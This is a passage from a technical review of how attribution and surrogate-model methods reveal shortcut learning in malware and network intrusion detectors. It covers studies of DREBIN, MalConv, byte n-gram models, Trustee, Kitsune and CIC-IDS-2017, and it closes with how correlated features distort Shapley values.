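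DREBIN's explainer may also understate how much an app's age affects its score. Like LIME's original scheme, it assigns no attribution to absent features, so it can't show when an old app scores as malicious largely because it lacks newer features.

#### Reversing the dates

Liu and colleagues then tested the trained DREBIN models on apps with the opposite dates. The model trained on old malware and new benign apps was 14.2% accurate on new malware and old benign apps. It caught 4.9% of the malware and, judging from its precision, flagged about 77% of the benign apps. The model trained on the opposite combination was 9.7% accurate on old malware and new benign apps.

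These results are strong evidence of a shortcut because guessing would be right 50% of the time. Malware changes over the years, so an ageing detector can become no better than guessing, but ageing alone would be unlikely to make it wrong nine times out of ten. A rule such as "new apps are benign" would make it wrong that often when the dates are reversed.

Another experiment kept the malware from 2010 and took the benign apps from each year up to 2020. Performance generally rose as the gap in years widened, whether the classes were equal in size or one was four times as large as the other. The share of benign apps with an added feature in the top ten also rose.

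Reversing the dates changes everything that differs between old and new apps, so it doesn't show how much the documented features contributed. Liu and colleagues found other features that the documentation did not mark as added, but that became important only when the benign apps were recent. They did not report deleting the documented features and retraining. XMal reached 98% accuracy with only 154 features on data with mismatched dates, so deleting a few obvious ones might change little.

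### Byte sequences and Microsoft's name

An auditor can look up an app permission by name, but a byte in a Windows program may be part of an instruction, a piece of text or padding. When attribution credits a raw-byte detector's decision to certain bytes, the auditor has to work out what those bytes are before judging whether they are a shortcut.

In *An Investigation of Byte N-Gram Features for Malware Classification*, Raff, Zak and colleagues (2016) studied detectors that check which short byte sequences a file contains. They started with the 200,000 six-byte sequences that occurred in the most files and trained a linear model with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The sequences with nonzero weights served as the explanation.

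They used two collections. The first followed common research practice, with malware from the public VirusShare archive and benign files mostly from Windows installations (268,236 of the 269,431 benign training files). The second, from an antivirus company, had 200,000 training files of each class and was meant to represent the files on people's desktop computers, apart from Microsoft's own programs.

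With the strongest penalty, the model trained on the first collection kept only 16 six-byte sequences. Several were fragments of the text "Microsoft Corporation", which most programs in a Windows installation contain. Raff and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to recognise files from Windows instead of malware.

Testing each model on the other collection supported this. Linear models trained on the Windows files were more than 99% accurate on test files collected in the same way, but 68% accurate on the antivirus company's files. Models trained on the company's files were 92% to 95% accurate on files from the same collection and about 87% accurate on the first collection.

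The first collection's training set included a few harmless programs from outside Windows, taken from the programming tools Cygwin and MinGW and from a freeware site. The model flagged 39% of the Cygwin and MinGW files and 43% of the freeware as malware, even though it had trained on them with the label "benign". These errors barely affected its overall score because there were so few of these files.

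The model trained on the company's files selected parts of the names KERNEL32.DLL, a Windows library, and GetProcAddress, one of its functions. Programs list the functions they import, so these names carry some information about what a program can do. Raff and colleagues consider them informative but note that a developer could extract them more simply.

However, much of what this model used has no clear meaning. Raff and colleagues joined neighbouring and overlapping sequences into longer ones. Of these, 17% were readable text and 43% were nearly constant bytes, which they suspect are a product of overfitting. They could not determine what the remaining 40% meant as a group. Small changes to their feature selection could also replace up to half of the chosen sequences without noticeably changing accuracy. A list of credited sequences may therefore be only one of many that would work equally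 well.

### MalConv and the file header

In *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) trained MalConv only on the antivirus company's files because models trained on Windows files had learned to recognize "from Microsoft" instead of "benign".

MalConv's design also makes its attributions patchy, even if useful evidence is spread throughout the file. The model divides the file into 500-byte windows, applies 128 filters to each, and keeps only each filter's strongest response in the file. A score therefore depends directly on at most 128 windows, or 64,000 of the two million bytes in the original version, and the gradient for all other bytes is zero.

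In *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019), Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a public version of MalConv, trained by other researchers, that reads one megabyte. They chose an empty file as the reference input over a file of zero bytes because MalConv gave the zero-filled file a 20% probability of being malware. They then added up the signed attributions within each part of the program.

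The PE header and optional header, which tell Windows how to load a program, received the most credit. The code section also received a substantial amount. Bytes in the DOS header received some credit towards "malicious" and some towards "benign". Demetrio and colleagues judged the emphasis on headers spurious. Modern Windows uses only two values in the DOS header, and they say the other bytes are the same in every Windows program.

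The paper's summary claims more than these results support. It says that MalConv makes almost no use of the code and data sections, but the paper's discussion says that the code section has a large impact. The plots behind the finding also appear to show a single malicious file, which is not enough to establish a general pattern.

The DOS header may receive some of its credit because the reference is an empty file. A byte that is the same in every program still differs from the empty file's padding, so it can receive credit even though it can't help separate malware from benign files. With a real program as the reference, it would receive none. The credit would be better evidence of a shortcut if the DOS bytes varied between the classes, for example because different compilers had written them.

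Bose, Barao and Liu published another analysis of MalConv in 2020. Perasso and colleagues cite it and Demetrio's study to support the view that these detectors use irrelevant features that could make them less robust.

### A deeper network and a more favourable verdict

Coull and Gardner (2019), in *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They worked at the security company FireEye and studied a network with five convolutional layers that reads the first 100 kilobytes of a file. They trained three versions:

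- one on 7.27 million files, half of them malware
- one on 15.62 million files, 20% of them malware
- one on the same larger set with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting

They tested all three versions on 16.55 million files collected later, from June to August 2018. The one with the smallest training set did best, with an F1 score of 0.943, compared with 0.919 and 0.869 for the others.

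To explain predictions, Coull and Gardner used GradientSHAP, which averages gradients between the input and many randomly chosen references. The references came from 4,000 real programs, half malicious and half benign. They applied the method to six files from the NotPetya, WannaCry and BadRabbit ransomware attacks and used parsing and disassembly to identify the credited bytes. Several had a clear meaning:

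- A checksum of zero in the header counted towards "malicious". It does no harm itself, but a large fraction of malware has an incorrect checksum.
- A missing security directory, which signed programs have, was also among the important features.
- The names of imported functions received credit, as did import and export tables inside an embedded program.
- The Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's linker adds when it assembles a program, counted towards "benign".

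Coull and Gardner judged these features informative because experts had already built similar ones into malware detectors by hand. The Rich header puzzled them at first, since its encrypted content looks effectively random. They believe the network detects only whether the header is present. Its presence indicates that the developer used Microsoft's tools, but malware writers often use others, such as Delphi.

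This interpretation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the header. The cue it describes is also close to the one that Raff and colleagues called a mistake in the n-gram models. Many more programs are built with Microsoft's tools than are made by Microsoft, and the build-tool cue may remain useful wherever malware writers prefer other tools. It would still count against a harmless program written in Delphi. Whether to call it a shortcut depends on how common such programs are where the detector will run.

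The networks performed well on later files, which suggests that their rules kept working over time. But the test files came from VirusTotal and ReversingLabs, two of the sources of the training files, so the test can't rule out that the networks relied on a cue specific to those collections.

#### Where the studies disagree

Coull and Gardner say their results "stand in stark contrast" to those of Demetrio and colleagues. In slides about the same work, FireEye (2019) used the milder "partly contradicts" and suggested that the key differences were model depth, training data and the way the network condenses its results. But the two studies used different networks, training data and reference inputs, and explained different files, so comparing them can't show which of these differences mattered.

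The two teams agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both found that header information had a large influence. Coull and Gardner found instruction sequences in the first layer of their network, but not among the features that mattered for the final score. So neither study shows a detector recognising malicious behaviour from the program's code.

They disagree mainly about the value of header information. A missing signature or an odd checksum can be evidence because an analyst can learn something from it about how someone produced the file, but a field that Windows ignores and that is the same in every program is not evidence of anything. Crediting "the header" as a whole combines both kinds of field, so an audit has to examine individual fields before calling the credit spurious.

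### Measuring credit by region

Perasso and colleagues tried to replace such case-by-case judgments with a number. They applied integrated gradients to 210 malicious and 210 benign files, using MalConv and a second network with FireEye's design. Both networks had been trained on EMBER, a public malware dataset. For each region R of a file, they calculated its share of the squared attribution and averaged this over the N files:

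r(R) = (1/N) Σₓ [ Σⱼ∈R IGⱼ(x)² / Σⱼ IGⱼ(x)² ]

The score for a network is then

score = r(code) − r(DOS header) − r(slack) − r(overlay)

A positive score means code received more attribution than the three supposedly irrelevant regions combined. The last column below is the remainder, calculated from the other four columns.

| Network | Files | DOS header | Slack | Code | Overlay | Rest of the file |
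|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Benign | 0.049 | 0.257 | 0.539 | 0 | 0.155 |
| MalConv | Malicious | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.327 |
| Second network | Benign | 0.023 | 0.408 | 0.480 | 0 | 0.089 |
| Second network | Malicious | 0.027 | 0.112 | 0.553 | 0 | 0.308 |

Perasso and colleagues report overall scores of 0.294 for MalConv and 0.250 for the second network. (The rows in their table average 0.291 and 0.232, in the same order.) They conclude that both networks rely mostly on code but also give considerable weight to spurious features, especially slack bytes in benign files.

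The overall score doesn't show the large difference between the classes. For the second network, the score is about 0.05 on benign files and 0.41 on malicious ones. The score also leaves out the PE header, the optional header and the data sections, which are in the last column and account for nearly a third of the squared attribution in malware. These include the headers that Demetrio and colleagues called misleading and some of the fields that Coull and Gardner called informative, so the score can't settle that dispute.

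#### Size, squares and signs

A large region can receive a large share of the credit simply because it has more bytes, as Perasso and colleagues acknowledge. If slack filled 10% of the bytes a network reads, evenly spread credit would give it a share of 0.10, and its 0.257 share for MalConv on benign files would be more than twice that. If slack filled 30%, 0.257 would be less than its even share. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the regions, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

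Correcting for size would make the DOS header look more important, since the header and its stub usually take up only a few hundred bytes. But with an empty file as the reference, constant bytes there also receive credit, so high credit per byte would not prove that the header separates the classes.

Squaring also gives extra weight to regions where a few bytes have very large attributions. If 100 bytes receive 1 point each and ten bytes elsewhere receive 10 points each, each group contributes 100 points to the prediction. Their sums of squares are 100 and 1,000, so the ten bytes would get 91% of the squared total. A slack share of 0.257 therefore does not mean that slack accounts for a quarter of MalConv's decision.

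Squaring the attributions also removes their sign, so the high figure for benign files doesn't show whether slack pushed them towards "benign" or "malicious". One reason not to assume "benign" is that slack usually consists of zeros, and a file of zeros tested by Demetrio and colleagues raised MalConv's malware probability to 20%. Zeros inside a real program may have a different effect, but only signed attributions would show it.

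#### The files and the part the networks read

All 210 benign files came from the system folder of one Windows 11 installation. The malware came from a separate test collection, with 30 files from each of seven families. The networks were trained on EMBER, so this choice of files did not create a shortcut in them, but the difference in slack between the classes could reflect how Microsoft builds its system files and have little to do with benign software in general. Adding benign programs from many other developers would test whether the difference persists.

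The figures for code also need careful interpretation. Many malicious files are obfuscated, with the usual code section renamed or removed, so Perasso and colleagues counted the first section marked as executable as code. In a compressed program, that section may hold mostly packed data, so credit there doesn't necessarily mean that the network responds to instructions.

The zeros for the overlay are probably weak evidence about the networks. MalConv reads one megabyte and the second network reads 100 kilobytes, but most of the files were longer than a megabyte. The overlay comes after the last section, so in those files it was usually cut off. Because their limits differ, the two networks also often read different parts of the same program, which makes their scores hard to compare.

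Perasso and colleagues did not follow the attribution with an ablation. An auditor could replace the slack bytes in the test files with slack from files of the other class, leave the networks unchanged, and count how many verdicts change. Replacing the same number of bytes elsewhere would show how much of the effect came from altering the file at all. If the new slack caused many more false alarms on benign files, that would be direct evidence that the detector relied on the original slack to recognise them.

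## Intrusion detectors: what attribution found in ports, timestamps and packet headers

Flow records have named columns, so an auditor can usually tell what a highly ranked feature measures. This makes intrusion detectors easier to judge than detectors that read raw bytes. Nadeem and colleagues used this in a tutorial that audits a botnet detector, from attribution to retraining.

### A complete audit of a botnet detector

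The CTU-13 collection consists of 13 recordings of virtual machines infected with real malware, together with harmless traffic. SHAP ranked the start time and source port near the top for Nadeem and colleagues' boosted tree model. When they removed both features and retrained the model, its balanced accuracy fell by 12 points. They also compared SHAP's ranking with a nine-node decision tree, small enough to read in full, and found that it too used these features to separate the classes.

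The start time counts seconds since 1970. A tree-based model can only compare it with thresholds from the recording period, so the model cannot distinguish between start times after the last threshold.

Automatic feature selection would probably have kept the start time and the source port, because they predict the label well. Nadeem and colleagues name three published detectors that used these faulty features. They say such cases are frequent, citing a 2022 study by D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues on the "contaminating effect" of metadata features in intrusion detectors.

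#### Explanations of single mistakes

Nadeem and colleagues also examined individual errors. For one false alarm, SHAP and LIME gave very different explanations. The table lists SHAP's five largest values and LIME's weights for the same features.

| Feature and value | SHAP value | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|
| Connection state, 54 | 0.234 | 0.01 |
| Bytes from the source, 186 | −0.176 | 0.00 |
| Start time | −0.121 | 0.14 |
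| Destination port, 80 | 0.112 | 0.12 |
| Source port, 1703 | −0.111 | 0.17 |

For this flow, the start time is the only feature that appears in the top three of both SHAP and LIME. Across all 140 flows, the two methods' top three features disagreed at a rate of 25.5%, so the disagreement here is higher than average. An auditor who looked only at SHAP's top three would have missed the source port, which LIME ranked first.

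Nadeem and colleagues blame the false alarm on the connection state and the source bytes, because the flow's values for these features occur almost only in malicious training flows. But the two SHAP values have opposite signs, so only one of the features can have pushed the score toward an alarm. After retraining without the start time and source port, two spurious features, the SHAP value of the connection state changed sign, to about −0.35. Those features had evidently affected how the model used a legitimate one.

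LEMNA's explanation of this flow was not useful because it gave one type-of-service field a coefficient of 1 and every other feature a coefficient below one billionth. Nadeem and colleagues left LEMNA out of their analysis, though they expect it to do better if numeric columns are first grouped into ranges.

A missed attack exposed a problem with the destination port, which had been kept as a legitimate feature. The attack flow went to port 3389, which Windows uses for remote desktop connections and which attackers often target. In CTU-13, however, mostly benign hosts use this port, so it counted strongly towards "benign". After retraining, the destination port still had the largest SHAP value for this flow, although the value fell from 0.54 to 0.15. A feature can therefore be legitimate in general but carry an artifact at one value, which an audit of whole features will miss.

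#### What the audit left untested

Nadeem and colleagues removed the start time and source port only together, so it is unclear how much of the 12-point fall is due to each. Training two more models, each without one of the columns, would have shown this. If removing either column alone had caused almost no fall, the two would be substitutes. If removing one alone had caused nearly the whole fall, the other would matter little to a newly trained model.

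Nadeem and colleagues tested the effect of the date on only one flow, and its verdict changed when they moved its start time. Moving every test flow back four weeks and counting the changed verdicts would show how often the verdict depends on the date. Replacing the source ports with random ones from the range that operating systems use would do the same for the port. The retrained models were also still tested on data from CTU-13, so their scores may reflect other cues from the laboratory, such as the one at port 3389.

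### Trustee: imitating a detector with a small tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) argue in *AI/ML for Network Security* that explanations of single predictions can mislead an auditor who happens to look at the wrong ones. Their tool, Trustee, summarises the whole detector as a decision tree. The tree is a surrogate model, meaning that it is trained to reproduce the detector's verdicts, whether or not they are correct.

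Fidelity measures how well the tree imitates the detector. For a detector that outputs classes, it is the F1 score of the tree's verdicts against the detector's. For one that outputs a number, such as an anomaly score, it is

R² = 1 − Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)² / Σ (sᵢ − s̄)²

where sᵢ is the detector's score for input i, tᵢ is the tree's score and s̄ is the detector's mean score. A value of 1 means perfect imitation, and 0 means the tree does no better than always predicting the mean. Negative values are worse than that.

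Trustee has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop searches for a tree with high fidelity:

1. Run the detector on the training data and record its verdicts.
2. Draw a random sample of these records and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a tree on the training part.
4. Find the test records on which the tree and the detector disagree, and add them to the data again with the detector's verdicts, so that later trees see more of the difficult cases.
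5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.

The outer loop repeats this search, prunes the best tree from each round, and picks the pruned tree that agrees most with the others on average. This guards against choosing a tree that depends on an unlucky sample. When Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on one detector without the outer loop, a few of the trees agreed with the rest only about 80% of the time. They suggest starting with 50 inner and 10 outer rounds, or 500 trees in total.

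An unpruned tree can have hundreds or thousands of nodes, too many for anyone to check. Each path from the root to a leaf is a rule. Trustee ranks these rules by how many records they classify and keeps the top k. The user chooses k, and the suggested starting value is ten. The pruned tree is readable, but it may lack the rule for a rare attack.

Trustee also supports a removal test, in which the auditor repeatedly removes the most important feature, retrains the detector and extracts a new tree. If accuracy hardly changes, Jacobs and colleagues treat this as a strong sign of spurious correlations, which the auditor should then confirm by examining the features. This check is essential because accuracy would also hold steady if the detector had several valid features that could replace one another.

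#### How a surrogate tree differs from an attribution

An attribution divides one score among the features. A surrogate tree gives rules for a whole dataset, including thresholds and combinations of features that a list of attributions doesn't contain, but the tree can leave out features that affect the score. The port-and-duration detector from the earlier sections raises an alarm above a score of 2, so a tree with a single split on the port reproduces all its verdicts. That tree omits duration, even though duration contributes 2 of the 6 points for a long laboratory flow.

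A surrogate can use a feature that the detector ignores. If the data had a MAC address column that always matched the port, a tree that split on the MAC address would have perfect fidelity. An auditor therefore has to test the tree's rules by changing the detector's inputs.

### What Trustee found in published detectors

Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to seven published models with public code and data and described four in detail. They warn that so few cases do not represent the field.

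#### A VPN detector that read the file format

The first model is a convolutional network that classifies whether a session went through a VPN, a service that sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel. It reads 784 bytes per session, and its developers reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee's tree matched all of the network's classifications on the test data with only three splits, on bytes 43, 47 and 49.

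The same byte position had different meanings in the two classes because all the non-VPN samples included an Ethernet header and about 90% of the VPN samples did not. In most VPN samples, byte 49 gave the transport protocol and was either 6 or 17, while in the non-VPN samples it was part of the sending machine's hardware address. Checking whether byte 49 is at most 17 therefore separates most sessions without using any information about VPNs.

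Jacobs and colleagues then overwrote these bytes in the VPN samples with values typical of non-VPN traffic. According to the tree, this should have made the network misclassify every VPN sample.

| Bytes changed | Average recall | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

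Changing the three bytes had no effect. The tree had matched every verdict on the original data, but it misidentified the bytes the network needed. Performance fell only after changes to whole ranges of bytes, which suggests that the headers contained many similar cues the network could use.

The last row supports the conclusion that the network depended on the start of each sample. Some of the fall may be because the altered bytes no longer formed valid headers. Changing 128 of the later bytes in each sample would have shown how large a fall such a change causes by itself.

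#### Heartbleed attacks that kept the connection open

The next detector is a random forest trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used dataset with benign traffic, 13 types of attack and 78 flow features. One of the attacks is Heartbleed, in which the attacker sends a short message but claims it is much longer. A vulnerable server fills the rest of its reply with data from its memory.

The test portion had only three Heartbleed flows but 680,000 from one type of flooding attack. Jacobs and colleagues balanced the training classes by repeating the rare flows. The full tree that Trustee extracted from the retrained forest had 899 nodes, so they kept only the top three branches. The first split identified all Heartbleed flows by the size of the server's largest packet. The Heartbleed branch covered 7% of the records, about the share each class would have if there were 14 of equal size. Without the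 balancing, the branch would almost certainly have been too small to be kept after pruning.

The same tree separated two password-guessing attacks by destination port, with thresholds just above 21 and 22, the standard ports for file transfer and remote login. A port indicates which service an attacker is targeting, but not whether anyone is guessing passwords.

After packet size was removed, the total time between the server's packets separated Heartbleed from other traffic almost as well. In the recorded traffic, the attackers had never closed the connection between messages, so these totals were very high.

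Jacobs and colleagues then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection after each successful reply. The forest detected none of them, which is strong evidence that it had learned patterns specific to one recording.

The forest's failure to catch the new attacks is also evidence that the tree doesn't fully explain the forest's decisions. The new attacks had maximum packet sizes similar to the old ones, so the tree's first rule should still have caught them. The forest must also have relied on another feature, probably the long connection times.

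#### Header bits that revealed the sender's location

nPrintML uses the individual bits of packet headers as features, 4,480 of them from the first five packets of a flow. Jacobs and colleagues reproduced its F1 score of 0.999 on CIC-IDS-2017. Trustee's tree started with bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field, a counter that each router on a packet's path reduces by one.

The benign traffic in this collection came from inside the network and the attacks came from outside. Operating systems commonly start a packet's time-to-live counter at 64 or 128, and each router lowers it by one. The first router changes 64 (01000000 in binary) to 63 (00111111), so the third bit goes from 0 to 1. The same bit changes in packets that start at 128, so it can show whether a packet came from outside. Another bit separates the flooding attacks, which came from a Windows machine that started the counter at 128,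 from the attacks launched from a Linux machine that started it at 64.

In the removal test, Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly deleted prominent features, including the TTL bits, and retrained the model until only the TCP options field was left. The F1 score was still 0.990. TCP options alone are unlikely to contain such good evidence of many different attacks, so the result suggests that there are artifacts throughout the headers.

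They also tested the original model on traffic from their university campus, labelled using alerts from Suricata, a conventional intrusion detection system. The average F1 score was 0.282. The model caught 14% of the port scans, in which an attacker looks for open services, and none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. In the training data, most port scans consisted of a single packet, and the model recognised them by the missing second packet, but most scans on the campus had one.

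The campus result is weaker evidence than the removal test because the attacks differed from those in the training data and some of the traffic without alerts may have been malicious. Even a detector without shortcuts would probably have lost some performance, though hardly this much.

#### Kitsune and the packet rate

Jacobs and colleagues also examined Kitsune. In the 2022 pitfall survey, Kitsune had done worse than a simple packet-count rule on its Mirai recording. Trustee's tree, pruned to three branches, had a fidelity of 0.94 and used packet counts per sending device over windows of about one minute and 1.5 seconds.

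To check this, they spread out the requests that the infected devices sent while searching for other devices. They made three versions of the recording, with limits of 10 to 50, 30 to 70 and 50 to 90 packets per second. Kitsune's anomaly scores fell with the packet rate, down to the level of benign traffic.

Unlike the comparison with the packet-count rule, this result is direct evidence that Kitsune relies on traffic volume. It doesn't show that Kitsune relies on the packet count specifically, because spreading out packets changes almost every statistic that Kitsune computes over a time window. Spreading them out also raised the scores of some benign packets, possibly because Kitsune computes their features from the surrounding traffic.

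### Detectors that a tree could not imitate

In *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) applied Trustee and SHAP to Kitsune and three newer detectors. HorusEye uses one modified autoencoder, ENIDrift uses a group of them, and HELAD combines an autoencoder with a network that processes sequences. The table gives Trustee's fidelity on the Mirai recording and on CIC-IDS-2017, before and after pruning to ten branches.

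| Detector | Mirai, full tree | Mirai, pruned | CIC-IDS-2017, full tree | CIC-IDS-2017, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.843 | 0.919 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | about 0 | −0.956 | −0.018 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | about 0 | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| HELAD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trustee worked reasonably well only for Kitsune and, on CIC-IDS-2017, for ENIDrift. Even for Kitsune, the full tree on the Mirai data had 133,377 nodes, and its fidelity was well below the 0.99 that Jacobs and colleagues reported. They used a balanced subset of the recording, which may explain some of the gap.

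On the Mirai data, the pruned trees for HorusEye and ENIDrift consisted of a single leaf, so they did not test any feature. Kumar and Thing still list the three features that HorusEye's tree used most. These must come from a fuller tree that predicted the scores worse than a constant would, so they don't show what HorusEye relies on. ENIDrift also turns each packet into 200 numbers with no fixed meaning, so knowing that it relies on number 44 doesn't help an auditor look for a shortcut.

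Kumar and Thing also measured how much Trustee and SHAP agreed. They took the flows that follow one path through the tree, ran SHAP on them, and calculated what share of the features on the path were also among SHAP's top features. The average over three paths was 0.381 for HorusEye, 0.167 for Kitsune and 0 for ENIDrift. They concluded that the two methods agree on HorusEye and conflict on the other two detectors.

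The scores don't support this conclusion. Kumar and Thing give Kitsune's three individual scores as 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.367, almost the same as HorusEye's score. Agreement with HorusEye's tree also means little because the tree is such a poor imitation. Kitsune computes the same statistics over five time windows, so the score can treat a packet count over ten seconds and one over a minute as a disagreement, even though both measure traffic volume.

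Other methods failed for practical reasons. LIME needs class probabilities, which none of these detectors provide, and the available LEMNA software did not support their designs. Running SHAP on HELAD would have needed 335 gigabytes of memory.

When Kumar and Thing ran the slowed-down Mirai recordings through the other detectors, HorusEye's scores fell, but less than Kitsune's had. HELAD's scores barely changed, and ENIDrift's showed no clear pattern. Changing the packet rate required no explanation method, so an auditor who already suspects a cue can test for it this way even on a detector that no surrogate can imitate. HELAD's result rules out only a strong dependence on the packet rate, and the detector may rely on other artifacts in the same recording.

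### Ranking packet fields without a detector

Wang and colleagues, whose masking experiments appeared earlier, look for suspicious fields before anyone trains a model. Their tool, BiasSeeker, measures how strongly each field of a packet is linked to the label. It uses adjusted mutual information:

AMI(X, Y) = [ I(X; Y) − E ] / [ max(H(X), H(Y)) − E ]

I(X; Y) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing field X reduces the uncertainty about label Y. H is the uncertainty of X or Y alone, and E is the mutual information expected by chance. Subtracting E corrects for fields with thousands of different values, which will seem to predict the label in any finite dataset. A score near 0 means no link beyond chance, and 1 is the maximum.

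A person then reviews the highest-ranked fields. Across 19 public datasets for identifying apps, VPN traffic and malware, addresses and ports consistently ranked near the top. The ranking can miss a shortcut that combines several fields, as can a model trained on a single column.

Wang and colleagues added checks for particular kinds of field, including TCP sequence numbers and timestamps. These stay close to their starting values throughout a session, so they can identify the session. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each field was linked to the label before and after replacing its absolute values with relative ones. The link weakened most for malware traffic, especially for timestamps, and least for VPN traffic.

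They also compared recordings of the same apps on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. The divergence between the two networks was 2.36 for the TCP window size (how much data a device is ready to receive) and 0.06 for packet length, where 0 would mean identical distributions. A classifier that relies on the window size may therefore fail on another network, even if the apps are the same.

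Their masking results show how well such rankings match the features the models rely on. The table gives the accuracy of NetMamba, a pre-trained neural network, and of a decision tree on six datasets. The first two datasets are for identifying apps, the next two for VPN traffic and the last two for malware.

| Dataset | NetMamba, all fields | Addresses and ports randomised | Sequence numbers blanked | Decision tree, all fields | Addresses and ports randomised | Sequence numbers blanked |
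|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | 94.7% | 91.6% | 93.6% | 89.4% | 85.6% | 89.2% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 98.9% | 98.1% | 98.3% | 97.0% | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| ISCXVPN2016 | 88.5% | 78.2% | 88.4% | 91.3% | 83.4% | 91.0% |
| SurfsharkVPN | 96.2% | 91.6% | 85.7% | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | 98.0% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Ransomware | 39.1% | 25.5% | 41.4% | 38.1% | 25.7% | 38.7% |

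Randomising addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of both models on all six datasets, although the loss was sometimes only about one point. In Wang and colleagues' own figures, blanking the server name slightly raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets, although they say it lowered the accuracy of both models on all six.

The SurfsharkVPN result shows the risk of relying on the statistics alone. Wang and colleagues concluded that sequence numbers were not strong shortcuts for VPN traffic, because the link to the label hardly changed. But on SurfsharkVPN, NetMamba lost more than ten points without sequence numbers, while the decision tree lost only 1.4. The test portions held only about 150 flows, but a ten-point fall averaged over three runs is unlikely to be chance. NetMamba reads several packets of a flow together, so it may have learned a pattern that a ranking of single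 packets misses.

### Cues that recur across datasets

Several kinds of cue come up repeatedly in these audits, and most have a simple cause in how people recorded the traffic.

| Cue | Where it appeared | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses and ports | CTU-13, CIC-IDS-2017, the datasets of Wang and colleagues | A few machines or services produced most of one class |
| Dates and timestamps | CTU-13, the benchmark of Roy and Minu | Experimenters recorded each class at different times |
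| Time-to-live | CIC-IDS-2017 | Attack machines were outside the network and benign ones inside |
| Traffic volume | The Mirai recording | The simulated attack was much heavier than the normal traffic |
| Habits of one attack tool | Heartbleed and port scans in CIC-IDS-2017 | Experimenters ran each attack in one way |
| File format | The VPN dataset | The two classes had different packet headers |

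The table is more useful as a list of cues to check for than as a measure of how common each one is. Three of its six rows include CIC-IDS-2017, and both studies of Kitsune used the same Mirai recording. Researchers also tend to publish the audits in which they found a shortcut.

A cue that dominates one dataset may matter little in another. The time-to-live field separated attacks from benign traffic in CIC-IDS-2017, but blanking it lowered NetMamba's score by at most 1.4 points on the six datasets of Wang and colleagues. Randomising it lowered the score by up to 5.7 points. The largest drop was on SurfsharkVPN, the smallest of the six, where random values probably do the most harm to training.

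## How correlated features distort attribution and ablation

The VPN detector in the previous section kept its performance when three header bytes changed, probably because many other bytes carried similar information. Such overlap is common in traffic data. It can lower a shortcut's attribution ranking and hide the shortcut from an auditor who removes one feature at a time.

### One cue in several columns

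Suppose the laboratory's flow records have another column, q, that always equals p. It might record whether a flow came from the attack machine's address, if only that machine used the suspicious port range. A detector can now produce its old scores by reading p, q or a mixture. If training spreads the weight evenly over both, the detector becomes

f = 1.5p + 1.5q + d + pd + qd

Every laboratory flow gets the same score as before, including 6 for the long attack. But with an all-zero reference, the Shapley values for p, q and d are now all 2. Each port column gets 1.5 points of its own plus half of its one-point interaction with duration.

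With four identical port columns, each column gets 1 point and duration still gets 2. Duration now ranks first even though it is uninformative in these data and the port columns together still account for 4 of the 6 points.

| Port columns | Credit of each | Credit of duration | Score lost when one is set to 0 | Accuracy with one set to 0 | Accuracy after retraining without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
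| 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 100% | 100% |

Setting all the port columns to 0 lowers attack scores by 5 points and accuracy to 50% in every row. But with four columns, an auditor who tests them one by one finds no loss of accuracy, because every attack still scores at least 2.25, above the alarm threshold of 2. Retraining without one column also doesn't reduce accuracy if the data contains even one copy of it.

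How a detector splits weight between correlated features depends on how it is trained. Ridge regression penalises squared weights, so it favours an even split. If two nearly identical features share a total weight of 3, the penalty is smaller for 1.5 each (1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5) than for 3 on one feature (3² = 9). Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, note that the lasso, which penalises absolute weights, tends to pick a few features from a correlated group.

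Correlation can also inflate a feature's attribution. In a linear detector, weights of 10 on p and −7 on q have the same effect on the laboratory data as a weight of 3 on p alone. The two columns would then receive shares of 10 and −7, and both would rank far above duration in magnitude.

### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

Now suppose that q is in the data but the detector doesn't use it, so f = 3p + d + 2pd again. Whether q gets credit depends on how the auditor fills in absent features when calculating v(S), the value of a subset S.

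SHAP's usual method, which draws them from the background sample, gives interventional Shapley values:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

The stricter method, which uses only flows that match the known features, gives conditional Shapley values, also known as observational:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here x_S holds the explained flow's values for the features in S, and X_rest holds the random values of the others.

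The interventional value of q is 0, because changing q never changes the score. The values of p and d stay at 4 and 2. For the conditional version, keep the convention that an unknown feature counts as 0, but let knowledge of q reveal p. Whichever port column comes first in an order then gets all the port's credit:

| Order | Credit to p | Credit to q | Credit to d |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, d | 3 | 0 | 3 |
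| p, d, q | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| q, p, d | 0 | 3 | 3 |
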